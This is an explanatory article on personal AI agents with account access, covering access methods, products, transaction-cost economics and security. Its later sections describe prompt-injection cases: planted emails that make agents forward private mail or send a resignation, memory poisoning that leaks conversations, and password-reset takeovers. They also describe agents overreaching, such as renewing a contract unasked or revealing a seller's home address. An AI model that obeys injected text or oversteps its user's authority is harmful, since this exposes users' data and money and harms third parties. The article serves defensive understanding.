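# Personal AI agents with access to email, calendars, documents and money: economic effects, security risks and delegated authority

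## What personal AI agents are and how they get access to accounts

A personal AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that acts for one person across several online services. It can read that person's email, put meetings in their calendar, fill in forms on websites and pay for things. The user is the person who gives the agent tasks and access to accounts. The agent provider is the company that builds or runs the agent, and the account provider is the bank, shop, airline or email service where the user already has an account. By December 2026, several large companies, including Meta (Muse) and OpenAI (dots), offered such agents to the public.

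Chatbots answer questions but leave any action to the user. The Associated Press used email to illustrate how agents differ in ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). A chatbot helps word an email, while an agent could in theory read a colleague's message, write a reply and send it.

The idea of a personal agent is older than language models. AI Engineer's *Personal Agents*, a guide for software developers, starts its history with Calendar Apprentice, a 1994 program by Tom Mitchell and colleagues that learned people's scheduling habits from their corrections. The history also covers Eric Horvitz's LookOut (1999), which turned emails into calendar proposals, and CALO, an office assistant that the research institute SRI began in 2003 with US defence funding and that contributed to Apple's Siri. The agents of 2026 keep working after the user closes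 the app, and they accept requests that no programmer planned for.

### How a language model comes to act

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot access an inbox by itself. To make an agent, the provider wraps the model in an ordinary program, called a harness, and gives it tools to search mail, read a calendar, open web pages and click buttons. The agent then works in a loop.

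The harness sends the model the user's goal, a description of each tool and a record of what has happened so far. The model then outputs either a message to the user or a request, in a fixed format, to use a tool. For example, it might request a search for messages from a certain airline. The harness runs the search, adds the results to the record and sends the record back to the model, which produces the next request. This continues until the model outputs a final report or the harness reaches an approval step, where the agent must stop until the user confirms an action.

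Because every turn starts from the record, an early mistake can carry into later turns. If the model misreads a date on the second turn, it will look for flights on the wrong day on the fifth. The record also fills up with text from emails and web pages, most of it written by strangers. This makes prompt injection possible, in which an agent wrongly treats a piece of that text as an instruction.

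The term "always-on" is slightly misleading for the newer products, because the loop doesn't have to run all day. The harness can save the record and stop until a timer or a new email starts it again. According to *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), an account by one of the Meta engineers behind Muse, the product has scheduled jobs of this kind and can also start subagents, which are further loops that each take a piece of the work.

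### One task from start to finish

Suppose a client moves a meeting in Chicago from Thursday to Friday, and the user tells the agent to rebook the flight and spend no more than $150 on the change.

The agent first searches the user's email for the airline's confirmation, which contains the booking number and fare rules, and for the client's message with the new time. Read-only access is enough for this step. It lets the agent see account data but not change anything or move money.

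The agent then checks the calendar. Friday's meeting ends at three and the user has dinner at home at eight, so only a few flights will work. Past entries may also show that the user likes to fly late. AI Engineer says an agent can use such a preference to rank the choices, but the preference doesn't give it permission to act on any of them.

Dealing with the airline is harder because it may offer no direct connection for agents. In that case, the agent opens the airline's website in a browser running on a computer in the provider's data centre, signs in as the user and finds the booking. It works by clicking and typing, and after each action it receives the new state of the page. Suppose the cheapest suitable flight costs $90 extra.

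That is within the user's limit, but consumer products generally ask the user to approve the purchase anyway. OpenAI's dots can pay through a feature named ChatGPT Wallet, but the user has to approve every purchase (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). Muse pays through Link, a service of the payments company Stripe. Once the user has approved, the airline takes the money and emails a new confirmation.

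The agent still has to move the calendar entry and write to the client. If it saves a draft in Gmail, it has changed the mailbox even though it hasn't sent anything. If it adds the client to a calendar invitation, the event exists even though the client hasn't accepted it. The user may also have edited the entry while the agent was waiting for approval, and an agent that doesn't check for this will overwrite the edit. Google Calendar gives each version of an event a tag and can reject a change if the agent's request names an old version. The agent then has to read the event again and reconsider the change, since the user may have had a reason for the edit.

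The agent mostly had to read email in the mailbox, but it could do whatever a customer can do at the airline, and it spent money at the checkout. These tasks require very different amounts of trust, and how far the user can keep the permissions separate depends on how the agent gets access to the accounts.

### Four ways into an account

A credential is a password, token or signed-in session that lets its holder act in an account. There are four common ways to give an agent one.

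The most careful way to give an agent access is through a limited token. Most large services issue these through a standard called OAuth. For example, the user signs in on Google's own page, sees what the agent is asking for and agrees. Google then issues an access token, a string of characters that the agent provider presents with each request. The token has a scope, the set of actions it permits, such as reading mail without sending it. The password stays with Google, which says it doesn't share it with any third-party app. The account provider also enforces the scope. On workplace accounts where an administrator lists the permitted scopes in advance, for example, Google refuses the token request if any requested scope is not on the list, according to Anthropic's setup instructions for its model Claude.

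Scopes are coarse, though. A token that lets an agent send mail lets it write to anybody. The user in the example meant the agent to write to the client about Friday, and no ordinary mail scope can limit it to that.

An app connector is a ready-made link between the agent and one service. It usually combines a token with a set of operations that the agent provider has built. Sesame (2026), a company with its own personal agents, says its Google connectors can search and read mail, apply labels, look up contacts, draft and send messages with the user's approval, and create, change or delete calendar events. Anthropic limits Claude to the one Google account the user has connected and to what that user could already see there (*Using the Gmail and Google Calendar integrations*). Meta built an initial set of connectors for Muse with the service providers, but Muse can also write its own connector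 for any other service that has a programming interface.

Google enforces the scope of the token. The agent provider sets the other limits on its own software, including Sesame's promise to ask before sending, and the user has to trust the provider to keep them.

Many shops and airlines have no connector, so an agent has to use their websites through a browser. When a person signs in to a website, the site gives the browser a small file called a cookie, and it treats any browser with that cookie as that person until the session ends. An agent can work inside such a session. OpenAI's earlier product did this in July 2025. *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an agent that browsed on its own computer and prompted the user to log in where a site required it. A session has no scope to limit what the agent can do, so an agent that signs in to change a flight could also cancel it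 or edit the passenger's address, unless the site asks for the password or a code again.

The last way is to let the agent use a stored password, so it can start a new session whenever the old one expires, even while the user is away. Dots can do this, with the user's permission, using logins saved in 1Password or ChatGPT's own password manager. Providers try to keep the password out of the model's reach. Meta stores credentials where the agent can't read them, and Anthropic's workplace system adds the key only as a request leaves for the outside service. This makes it harder for an agent to leak the password, but doesn't limit what the agent can do once it is signed in.

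| Way in | What it lets the agent do | How the user withdraws it |
|---|---|---|
| Limited token | Only the actions within its scope | Remove the agent in the account provider's settings |
| App connector | The operations on the agent provider's menu, within the scope of any token underneath | Disconnect it in the agent's settings or at the account provider |
| Signed-in browser session | Nearly everything the website offers a signed-in customer | Sign out in the agent's browser, or sign out all devices at the account provider |
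| Stored password | The same as a session, with the power to sign in again later | Delete the saved login, end open sessions and, to be safe, change the password |

Tokens are the easiest form of access to revoke. According to alfred_'s *Getting Started*, users can disconnect its email agent in alfred_'s settings or in their Google account, and either immediately stops the agent from reading or sending mail. Revoking access through a password takes more care, because some sites keep existing sessions open after the password is changed.

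Google warns users that an app may keep the data they have already shared with it after they disconnect it, and that they must ask the app's maker to delete it. Disconnecting an agent also doesn't recall the emails it has already sent.

### The products in December 2026

Meta launched Muse on September 8, 2026, at first only for adults in the United States, who could use it through its own app or WhatsApp. Each user's agent runs on its own virtual machine, an isolated computer in the cloud with a browser and storage. That machine also holds the user's data and the credentials for every connected service. Users can connect email, Instagram and Facebook, as well as things like a car or a home.

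Meta's agent Muse has a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*. The $20 plan includes 500 million tokens a week and the $100 plan includes 3 billion, according to a TechCrunch report cited by Owen (2026) in *What Muse's paid-only AI phone calls mean for you*. These tokens are units of text that the model processes, not access tokens. Since November, paying subscribers have also been able to use Muse to phone businesses in the United States, though many of those businesses apparently hang up on AI callers.

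Muse spread quickly, and by November 24 it was also available in Canada, Japan, Singapore, Australia and the UK (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta expands Muse to the U.K.*). The British launch shows two of the ways an agent can get access. Meta signed up retailers and other businesses, including Argos, Ocado and Marks & Spencer. Users can connect their personal accounts with some of these partners so that Muse can reorder their usual shopping, while on the other partners' websites it navigates as any visitor would.

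OpenAI announced dots on September 29, three weeks after Muse, and offered them to a narrower group, subscribers on its Pro, Business and Enterprise plans, with one dot per user. Fried (2026), in *Meet OpenAI's "dots"*, reports that each dot ran on the company's GPT-6 Astra model and had its own cloud computer. Users could assign work by text message, Slack or Microsoft Teams. OpenAI left out the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*, suspected that strict privacy law was the reason, given how much a dot remembers about its user. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, explained the restriction to expensive plans to Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, by saying that dots need a lot of computing power and that a small launch would help the company learn how people use them.

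OpenAI lifted both limits on December 2. It added dots to ChatGPT Plus, which costs $20 a month, where a personal account had previously needed Pro, from $100. It also opened them to the three European areas it had left out. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that notices a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. Dots work with more than 10,000 plugins, OpenAI's name for its add-on connections. *OpenAI розгортає агента Dots для ChatGPT Plus* (Сизов, 2026) lists Gmail, Google Drive, Slack, the restaurant-booking service OpenTable and the grocery service Instacart among them. Users can still pay through Wallet only in the United States.

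OpenClaw does the same kind of work but is self-hosted, meaning that the user installs it on their own computer or a rented server and doesn't have to wait for a launch in their country. Shipper (2026), in *Vibe Check*, groups it with Muse and dots as an agent that retains context and keeps working over time. Its cost depends on the machine and the language model the user connects to it, so it has no single monthly price to compare with the others. The user also decides which accounts to connect and by which of the four routes. The credentials are then stored on a machine that the user has to keep secure without a provider's security team. Tailscale, which makes private-network software, promotes its product as a way to make OpenClaw safer to use.

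Google has moved towards agents in steps. According to its help pages, its Gemini assistant can summarise Gmail, create calendar events and send WhatsApp messages from an Android phone, with the user's permission. In February 2026 Google announced a limited preview in which Gemini carries out longer tasks in the background, at first mainly ordering food and groceries and booking rides. The user can watch, take over or stop it. In August the company announced that users could give a system named Spark scheduled work across several apps, including jobs lasting days or weeks.

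Anthropic's Gmail and Calendar integrations were more limited at first, and Claude looked at the user's data only when a question called for it. The company now also documents a workplace version, in which colleagues write to Claude in a shared channel and it uses connections to the organisation's Google accounts. Apple is behind the other companies. When dots came out, Fried judged that Apple's AI was not really at the agent stage, but she expected the revamped Siri to matter anyway because of its place on the iPhone.

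## The case for delegating: cheaper searching, bargaining and administration

People who favour personal agents argue mostly that software can now do the work surrounding a purchase for very little money. Economists call this kind of effort a transaction cost. In the example of the rebooked flight, the airline charged $90 for the change, but without an agent the user would also have had to find the booking, compare flights, get through the airline's website and write to the client.

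### What it costs to use a market

The idea comes from the British economist Ronald Coase, who asked why businesses pay managers to coordinate work if prices can do it. His answer, in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), was that using prices has costs, because people have to find out what the prices are and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. *The Firm, the Market, and the Law* (Coase, 1988) gives a fuller list: finding someone to deal with, telling people the terms, bargaining, drawing up the contract and checking that the other side keeps to it. Coase also quotes the economist Carl Dahlman, who sorted these costs into search and information, bargaining and decision, and policing and enforcement.

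A firm saves some of these costs by replacing many contracts with one. In return for a wage, an employee agrees to follow the employer's directions within limits, so the two don't have to bargain over every task. But managing people costs money too, and managers make more mistakes as a firm grows. Coase argued that a firm expands until organising one more transaction inside it costs as much as carrying it out on the market or in another firm.

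Transaction costs also determine which trades happen. In his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production*, Coase (1991) pointed out that an exchange doesn't take place if it costs more to arrange than it would gain. A household might save $60 a year by changing its insurer but stay put because the change would take an afternoon. If an agent could do it for a few cents, the household would switch, and the insurer would have to compete for customers it could previously take for granted.

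The effect of cheaper transactions on firms is less clear. In a footnote to his 1937 article, Coase observed that an invention such as the telephone lowers the cost of both managing and using the market, so firms grow or shrink depending on which cost falls more. Economists now disagree about whether agents will make firms grow or shrink. *The Headless Firm* (2026) predicts that cheaper outside contracting may shrink firms, but unevenly because some business systems are expensive to replace. In *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), Hadfield and Koh suggest that agents could make coordination inside a firm much cheaper, which would help large firms spread into many markets.

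### Why people would use agents, and who would supply them

*The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, gives the fullest version of the optimists' argument. It is a chapter for a book on the economics of advanced AI from the National Bureau of Economic Research, a US research organisation. The chapter discloses that one of its five authors, Andrey Fradkin, worked at Amazon. It notes that most of the costs on Coase's list are labour costs. Learning prices, negotiating, and writing and monitoring contracts take people's time, and an agent could do them at very low marginal cost.

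They describe the demand for agents as derived demand, meaning that people want the result, such as a list of gas grill prices, rather than the agent itself. A person will use an agent if it makes better decisions than they would, or if it makes similar or even slightly worse ones with much less effort.

David Rothschild, an economist at Microsoft Research, complains in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good* that researchers often compare agents with a nearly all-knowing ideal instead of with the people the agents would help or replace. For example, someone who doesn't know what they want from a sofa would confuse a human assistant too.

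Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to be adopted first where people already pay human agents or rely on large matching platforms, as in housing and job search. In these markets, the stakes are high, there are many options to evaluate, and one side usually has much more experience. For example, a family may buy a home once a decade from people who deal in homes every day. An AI agent that draws on millions of past transactions could reduce that disadvantage.

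In the same market, delegation is harder for buyers than for sellers. A home seller mostly cares about the price and speed of the sale, while a buyer cares about the commute, the schools, the layout, the light and dozens of other things. Small errors in describing these preferences can add up and lead an agent to choose the wrong house. The authors therefore expect the number of things a person cares about to be a good predictor of whether they will use an agent.

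Rothschild agrees about high-stakes markets for the early years, but thinks the larger gains may come later from huge numbers of very small trades. An agent could buy single pieces of content for less than a cent each, which no person would stop to approve. Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025), in slides for a workshop on the chapter, similarly predict that the big efficiency gains will come when agents carry out several tasks in a row without human approval between them. As of December 2026, consumer agents generally still stop for approval before each purchase, so these predictions remain untested in products people can buy.

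The slides also acknowledge that some people like running errands, citing an essay by the novelist Kurt Vonnegut about the pleasure of going out to buy envelopes.

On the supply side, AI agents differ from human agents mainly because software can be copied. The best estate agents are scarce and often charge a percentage of the sale, while a provider can run another copy of a good AI agent for little more than the cost of computing. Shahidi and colleagues expect this low copying cost to hold prices down. But if an agent performs better with more computing power, users may pay more when more is at stake. Providers could also give agents away and earn money from ads, or bundle them with phones or deliveries.

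The paper divides agents by who supplies them. A "bring-your-own" agent works for its user across many shops and carries the user's preferences from one to the next. A "bowling-shoe" agent, named after the shoes that bowling alleys lend out, belongs to the platform where the user is buying. It is convenient and has access to the platform's own data, but the platform may use it to steer customers. Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus is a bowling-shoe agent, while Muse and dots are closer to bring-your-own agents.

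If many people used capable agents, sellers would have to change. Some phone companies profit from customers who misjudge how much they will use their phones and choose the wrong contract. An agent that knew a customer's usage could choose a better contract. Agents also don't get tired of bargaining, so one could start negotiating with many landlords at once in January 2026 for a summer 2027 rental, and keep going.

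The chapter is cautious about how much of this buyers would keep. Price differences between sellers largely survived the internet, although many economists had expected it to eliminate them. Sellers can make prices harder to compare, and agents that know each customer's tastes may allow sellers to charge more for a close match. Some benefits also cancel out when everyone uses an agent. One applicant with an agent can send better job applications, but when all applicants do so, employers receive far more of them and have more trouble finding the right person. The chapter leaves the overall effect on welfare as an empirical question.

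### Market designs that people had no time for

Economists have long known of ways to run markets that work well in theory but ask too much of the people in them. One is deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. In a labour market it would work as follows:

1. Every worker ranks the employers, and every employer ranks the workers.
2. Each worker applies to their first choice. Each employer provisionally keeps the applicants it likes best, up to the number of jobs it has, and rejects the rest.
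3. Each rejected worker applies to the next employer on their list. An employer can drop someone it had kept if a better applicant arrives.
4. The process stops when no rejected worker has anywhere left to apply.

The result is stable, meaning no worker and employer would both prefer each other to the matches they got. The workers, who make the proposals here, also can't do better by lying about their rankings. But the first step is impractical because nobody can rank thousands of jobs. Shahidi and colleagues think an agent could produce the ranking from a paragraph about what a person wants, or from their past choices. In an early test of the idea, *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) compares deferred acceptance and similar designs with free negotiation between agents.

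The guarantees apply only to the rankings the agents submit. If an agent misjudges its user's preferences, the match can be stable under those rankings and still give the user a job they don't want.

Agents could also ask questions that people avoid. A job applicant may want to know about maternity leave but worry about what the employer will infer from the question. In the chapter's proposal, both sides commit in advance to let their agents ask every legally permitted question and pass on only the relevant answers. Since every applicant's agent asks about maternity leave, the employer learns nothing from the question.

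The workshop slides extend the idea with the example of a person searching for toothpaste. The person's agent sends sellers a file on the user's preferences and dental history and a formula for scoring offers, then asks for bids within 10 milliseconds. Because an agent's time costs almost nothing, it can run an auction for a purchase too small to justify a person's time.

In *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon* (2025), Kevin Bryan, an economist at the University of Toronto, doubts that such gains will come quickly. He asks who would sign a 20,000-page contract that two agents had negotiated, and whether that person should be liable for terms they couldn't read. He compares agents to electricity and engines on farms. A farmer could replace a gas lamp with an electric light as soon as the wires arrived, but the greater benefits came from tractors and water pumps, which needed new equipment,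 mechanics, grain stores and power grids. Bryan therefore expects the benefits of agents to lag behind their technical ability, perhaps by many years. His objection seems strongest against the new market designs, which need many parties to change at once, and weaker for tasks like rebooking a flight, where the agent can use the airline's existing website.

### Open and closed networks of agents

*The Agentic Economy* (Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues at Microsoft Research, 2025; revised February 2026) examines what happens when businesses have agents too. It calls the customer's agent an assistant agent and the business's agent a service agent, and argues that the largest benefits will come when the two can communicate directly.

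Most assistants currently click through websites built for people, so they can request only what the websites' forms allow. A caterer's site, for example, may have just a contact form, and staff follow up on anything unusual. An assistant agent could instead describe the guests, allergies and budget to several caterers' service agents and get offers straight away.

This would also make it easier for customers to switch businesses. Someone who wants a new tax preparer has to explain their finances all over again, which may be enough to keep them with the old one. If their assistant can do the explaining, they have more preparers to choose from, and good preparers can reach more customers. Platforms such as Amazon and Expedia, which earn fees partly by standardising how buyers and sellers communicate, could lose some of their power. They would still be useful for vetting sellers and settling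 disputes.

How much choice people gain depends on which agents can deal with each other. The paper describes two possibilities. In an open "web of agents", any agent could join and trade with any other, much as any browser can open any website. In an "agentic walled garden", a company would offer an agent, perhaps free, but restrict which other agents it could deal with. The service agents Meta launched for business pages in March 2025 were an early example, because only users of Meta's platforms could reach them.

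The company that runs a closed network can keep out fraudulent sellers, publish ratings and insure users against an agent's mistakes. But it can also charge high fees and shut out rivals, and a person might end up with one agent for work and another for home that can't coordinate. An open network would avoid this dependence on one company, but businesses and governments would first have to agree on standards and on ways to tell which agents to trust.

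In his comment on the NBER chapter, Rothschild predicts that customers will eventually bring their own agents. He doesn't think those agents can go on imitating human visitors, because many businesses see that as hostile and already restrict it. He also warns that platforms could keep switching costs high by preventing their agents from communicating with outsiders. The platforms would then capture much of the gain that Shahidi and colleagues predict. Better models wouldn't solve this, because the obstacle would be a company's rules. When Muse launched in Britain, only some partners offered account connections.

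### People who never had an assistant

Wealthy people can already pay assistants, accountants and lawyers to handle their affairs, so many optimists think agents will most help everyone else, who would be getting such help for the first time. Brookings' *Should consumers and businesses use AI assistants?* (2025) describes them as a way to replicate a human assistant in an app, for example by sorting email, arranging travel and paying the rent at the start of the month. It also urges governments to close the digital divide so that everyone who wants such an assistant can get one.

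Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, makes a much more ambitious version of the claim in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay dated August 10, 2026. He predicts that everyone will have a personal agent working around the clock on their health, career, finances and home. Students would get extra help that is now limited to those whose parents can pay for it. Meta would offer free versions to billions of people, and those who wanted more computing power would buy it at auction.

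Zuckerberg supports the argument by imagining superintelligent lawyers. If only one person had one, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when in the wrong. If everyone had one, he argues, justice would be fairer than it is today, when the two sides often differ in skill and money.

The argument works only if the lawyers are about equally good, and the auction makes that doubtful. If more computing power produces a better agent, as Shahidi and colleagues think possible, the richer side can still buy the better lawyer. Zuckerberg says the auction would direct capacity to whatever people collectively find most valuable, but bids also depend on how much money people have. Free agents could still do a lot for someone who now has no help. Meta also has a commercial interest in the argument, since four weeks later it launched Muse, with free and paid versions.

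### When delegation pays

A simple calculation shows what the case depends on. Delegation pays when:

value of an hour × (hours saved − hours spent briefing and checking) > fee + expected loss

The expected loss is the chance that something goes wrong multiplied by what it would cost. As an illustration, suppose an agent saves its user 6 hours a month, and the user spends 2 hours instructing it and checking the results. The user values an hour at $30 and pays a fee of $20 a month.

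The 4 hours gained are worth $120, which leaves $100 after the fee. The user therefore breaks even at an expected loss of $100 a month. If the only possible loss is $5,000, that is a 2% chance each month, or about a 22% chance of at least one such loss over a year.

The result is sensitive to the time spent checking. If checking takes the user 4 hours, the net saving falls to 2 hours and the break-even risk to 0.8%. Skipping the checks to save time may raise the risk. An agent that only searches, and leaves the purchase to the user, would probably save fewer hours but couldn't spend the $5,000.

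The calculation also complicates the claim about who gains most, because a safe agent may matter even more than a cheap one to people on low incomes. Someone who values an hour at $15 breaks even at a risk of 0.8%, or 1.2% if the agent is free. They are also less likely to have $5,000 to spare, and an average doesn't capture the harm of missing a rent payment.

So far, the user has borne the whole loss. If a bank, a shop or the agent provider bears part of it, the user can accept a much higher risk and still come out ahead:

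| User's share of a $5,000 loss | Cost to the user | Monthly risk at which the user breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $5,000 | 2% |
| 50% | $2,500 | 4% |
| 20% | $1,000 | 10% |

The refund shifts part of the loss to the bank without reducing the total. Suppose the monthly risk is 5% and the bank refunds 80% of any loss. The expected loss is $250 a month, of which the user bears $50 and the bank $200. The user is still $50 a month better off with the agent and will keep it, but the user and the bank together are $150 a month worse off than they would be without it.

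The bank is unlikely to accept this for long. It could raise its charges, demand better safeguards or try to keep agents out. Horton and colleagues predict that if users can get out of commitments by blaming their agents, nobody will let them use agents. A rule that made the agent's provider bear the loss would at least give it a reason to make the agent safer, though users might pay higher fees as a result.

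Coase's theory explains why the choice of rule matters. If bargaining cost nothing, the user, the bank and the agent provider would agree on whatever arrangement made them best off as a group, regardless of who was liable at the start. In practice a bank can't negotiate with each customer about each agent, so the law largely determines who has a reason to prevent the loss. Bargaining is even less likely to help people outside the arrangement. If the agent in the Chicago example sent the client's private emails to a stranger, the client would be harmed in a way the user never took into account.

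## The case for caution: agents that read untrusted messages while holding access

An agent could send a client's private emails to a stranger because the stranger wrote to it. To be useful, an agent has to read incoming mail, and anyone can send mail. The language model that reads it can't reliably tell the user's instructions from a stranger's. If the agent can also act in the user's accounts, the stranger may be able to use some of that access by sending a message.

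### One stream of text

The model receives the user's request and strangers' emails in a single sequence of text tokens. The harness can label an email as an email, but the label is just more text. As *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) explains, models therefore have no hard boundary between instructions and data. Training teaches a model to give the user's words priority, but the model doesn't always do so.

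Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the morning's email, and one message, from a stranger, includes a request for any AI reading it to write in rhyme. The text the model reads now contains two requests in plain English, one from the user and one from the stranger. If the model doesn't distinguish between them, it writes the user's summary in rhyme.

A rhyming summary is harmless, but the stranger needed no password or account access to change what the agent does. This kind of attack is called prompt injection. Simon Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term, distinguishes it in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* from jailbreaking, in which people trick a model into producing something its maker forbids. Prompt injection can harm the user, whereas jailbreaking mostly embarrasses the maker.

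Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types text into a website's form and the database runs it as a command. Programmers learned to prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never runs the text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against expecting a similar fix for prompt injection, because a database handles commands and data differently, while a language model only predicts the next token.

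Nobody has proved that prompt injection can't be fixed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, conjectures that persistent attackers will always get around defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, call the problem unsolvable but also say they don't know whether someone could build an immune model. The companies that sell agents aren't promising a fix either. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) says that prompt injection, like online scams, is unlikely ever to be fully solved. In June 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) still listed defending against it as ongoing work.

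### The confused deputy

Programs given too much authority caused trouble long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that turns code into something a computer can run, and let it write files in the compiler's own directory to keep usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory.

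Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging notes, and one customer named the billing file. The customer had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the debugging notes overwrite the billing records.

The compiler had followed its instructions correctly. Hardy concluded that the problem arose because it held authority from two sources, Tymshare and the customer, and could not indicate which one it was using. An agent that reads a stranger's email has a similar problem, because the request comes from the stranger and the authority comes from the user. If the agent acts on the request, Gmail sends the message because the token is valid.

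Hardy's solution was a capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to use it. A customer would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and no customer had one for the billing records. David C accepts that such fixes work for ordinary programs, but calls language models "inherently confusable" and recommends limiting the damage they can do. He cites a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's.

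The rule would interrupt the Chicago rebooking. The client can ask for a Friday meeting but can't charge the user's card or edit the user's calendar. After reading the client's email, the agent couldn't do those things either without the user's involvement. That is much safer, but it gives up the long runs of unsupervised work that economists expect to produce the largest gains.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

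Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a simpler test that users can apply themselves. An agent is vulnerable to data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker could have written, and a way to send information out. An attacker can't use the agent to steal private data that it can't access or can't send out.

The agent in the Chicago example had all of these from the start. It could search the mailbox, read emails and web pages written by other people, and write to the client. Blocking it from sending email wouldn't have been enough, because a request to open a web page can also carry information to whoever runs the site.

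Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found this kind of weakness. The makers fixed almost all of these weaknesses promptly, usually by blocking the route through which an attacker could extract data. But no maker can do this for a user who combines tools from several companies, as someone running OpenClaw might.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published ten months before Muse, turns the idea into a rule for developers. Until they can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

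- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

The last property is broader than Willison's, since it covers deleting a file or paying a bill even if no information leaks. An agent that needs all the properties shouldn't act unless a person approves its actions or the developer provides some other reliable check.

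Meta applies the rule to an imaginary Email-Bot. A spam message tells the bot to gather the user's private emails and forward them to the attacker. Removing any one of the properties stops the attack, at some cost to the user:

| What the developer restricts | How Email-Bot works | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs | It reads mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends | Help with airlines, shops and new contacts |
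| Private data | It has no access to the real mailbox, for example because it runs in a test environment | Most of the reason to have an email agent |
| Outside action | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | Some of the time saved |

Restricting whose messages an agent can read protects less than it seems to, because a friend can forward a stranger's text or lose control of their own account. Consumer agents mostly rely on approval steps instead. Meta acknowledges that users may approve a warning without reading it, and that approval is poorly suited to background work. This is a problem for products like Muse and dots, whose main attraction is that they keep working while the user is away.

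### Why email is especially sensitive

Martin Fowler, a well-known writer on software development, understands why people want help with their inboxes. In *Agentic Email* (2026), he calls his own email "a vexing toad squatting on my life". But he finds it "deeply scary" to give an agent direct access to it, because a mailbox has all three parts of the trifecta. It contains years of private information, accepts text from anyone who knows the address and can send messages to anybody.

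Access to email can also give access to other accounts. When a customer forgets a password, many websites email a link or code for setting a new one, and whoever can read that email can often take over the account. Fowler worries that an attacker could request a reset and get the agent to hand over the message, even if the user never connected the agent to that account.

Read-only access to email doesn't let an agent move money, but it does let the agent read messages, such as those with password-reset links, that could let someone else into an account that holds money. If the agent can also send text out, even through another app, an attacker may be able to get those messages. Accounts that require a further check outside email are better protected.

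Access to email also lets an agent send messages as the user. A friend has little reason to doubt a message from the user's real address, so an attacker could use the agent to defraud people who have never used an agent. In a demonstration by OpenAI, a planted email led an agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply.

Hostile text can keep influencing an agent after the task ends if the agent saves it in memory. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a flaw in ChatGPT's Mac app that let an untrusted document or website plant instructions in the app's saved memories. The app then sent the user's later conversations to an attacker. The World Economic Forum's *From chatbots to personal assistants* (2026) says that sharing one memory across email, documents and other tools makes agents more helpful but also puts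 a great deal of personal information in one place.

One person Fowler spoke to lets the agent read email but gives it no internet connection. The agent writes its suggested replies to a plain text file for a person to review. Plain text has no formatting that could hide instructions. Fowler thinks this setup avoids the worst of the danger, though it makes the agent far less capable. For the Chicago trip, the agent could find the booking and draft a note to the client, but the user would have to deal with the airline.

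In February 2026, Fowler hadn't heard of any major security disaster caused by email agents and acknowledged that he might be alarmist. But his argument is about what attackers could do if they tried, so the lack of known disasters at that early stage is only weak evidence against it.

### Attackers, mistakes and overreach

An agent can also cause harm when nobody is attacking it. In *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* (2026), cybersecurity expert Hed Kovetz told CBS News that he would love the help but didn't trust Muse or dots with his email or bank details. He feared that agents could be "taken advantage of" or go beyond their users' instructions. Like any software, they can also make mistakes.

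The Chicago trip could go wrong in several ways. An attacker's email might trick the agent into sending the user's travel plans to a stranger. The agent might misread a date and book a flight on the wrong day. Or it might buy a year's membership in the airline's travel club to get a lower change fee. The total could still be under the user's $150 limit, but the user asked for a new flight and never agreed to join a club.

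OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives a similar example of overreach. An agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so work can continue. The company may allow payments of that size to that vendor, but it hasn't authorised the agent to sign a new contract. An employee would probably ask first, and conventional software would stop because its rules don't cover the case.

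Real cases can be hard to classify. Grantham-Philips (2026), in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, reports that a Toronto man was using Muse to sell a keyboard when it agreed to a deal and gave the buyer his home address without his knowledge. The buyer was genuine, so there was no attack. Whether Muse made a mistake or exceeded its instructions depends on how much of the sale the man had meant to leave to it.

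A filter for hostile text won't stop an agent from misreading a date, and Meta states that its Rule of Two doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore recommends enforcing limits outside the model, at the point where the agent acts. A rule that blocks payments to new recipients applies whether the request came from an attacker, an error or an overeager agent. The hard part is writing rules that match what the user meant. For example, a $150 limit would have allowed the travel club payment.

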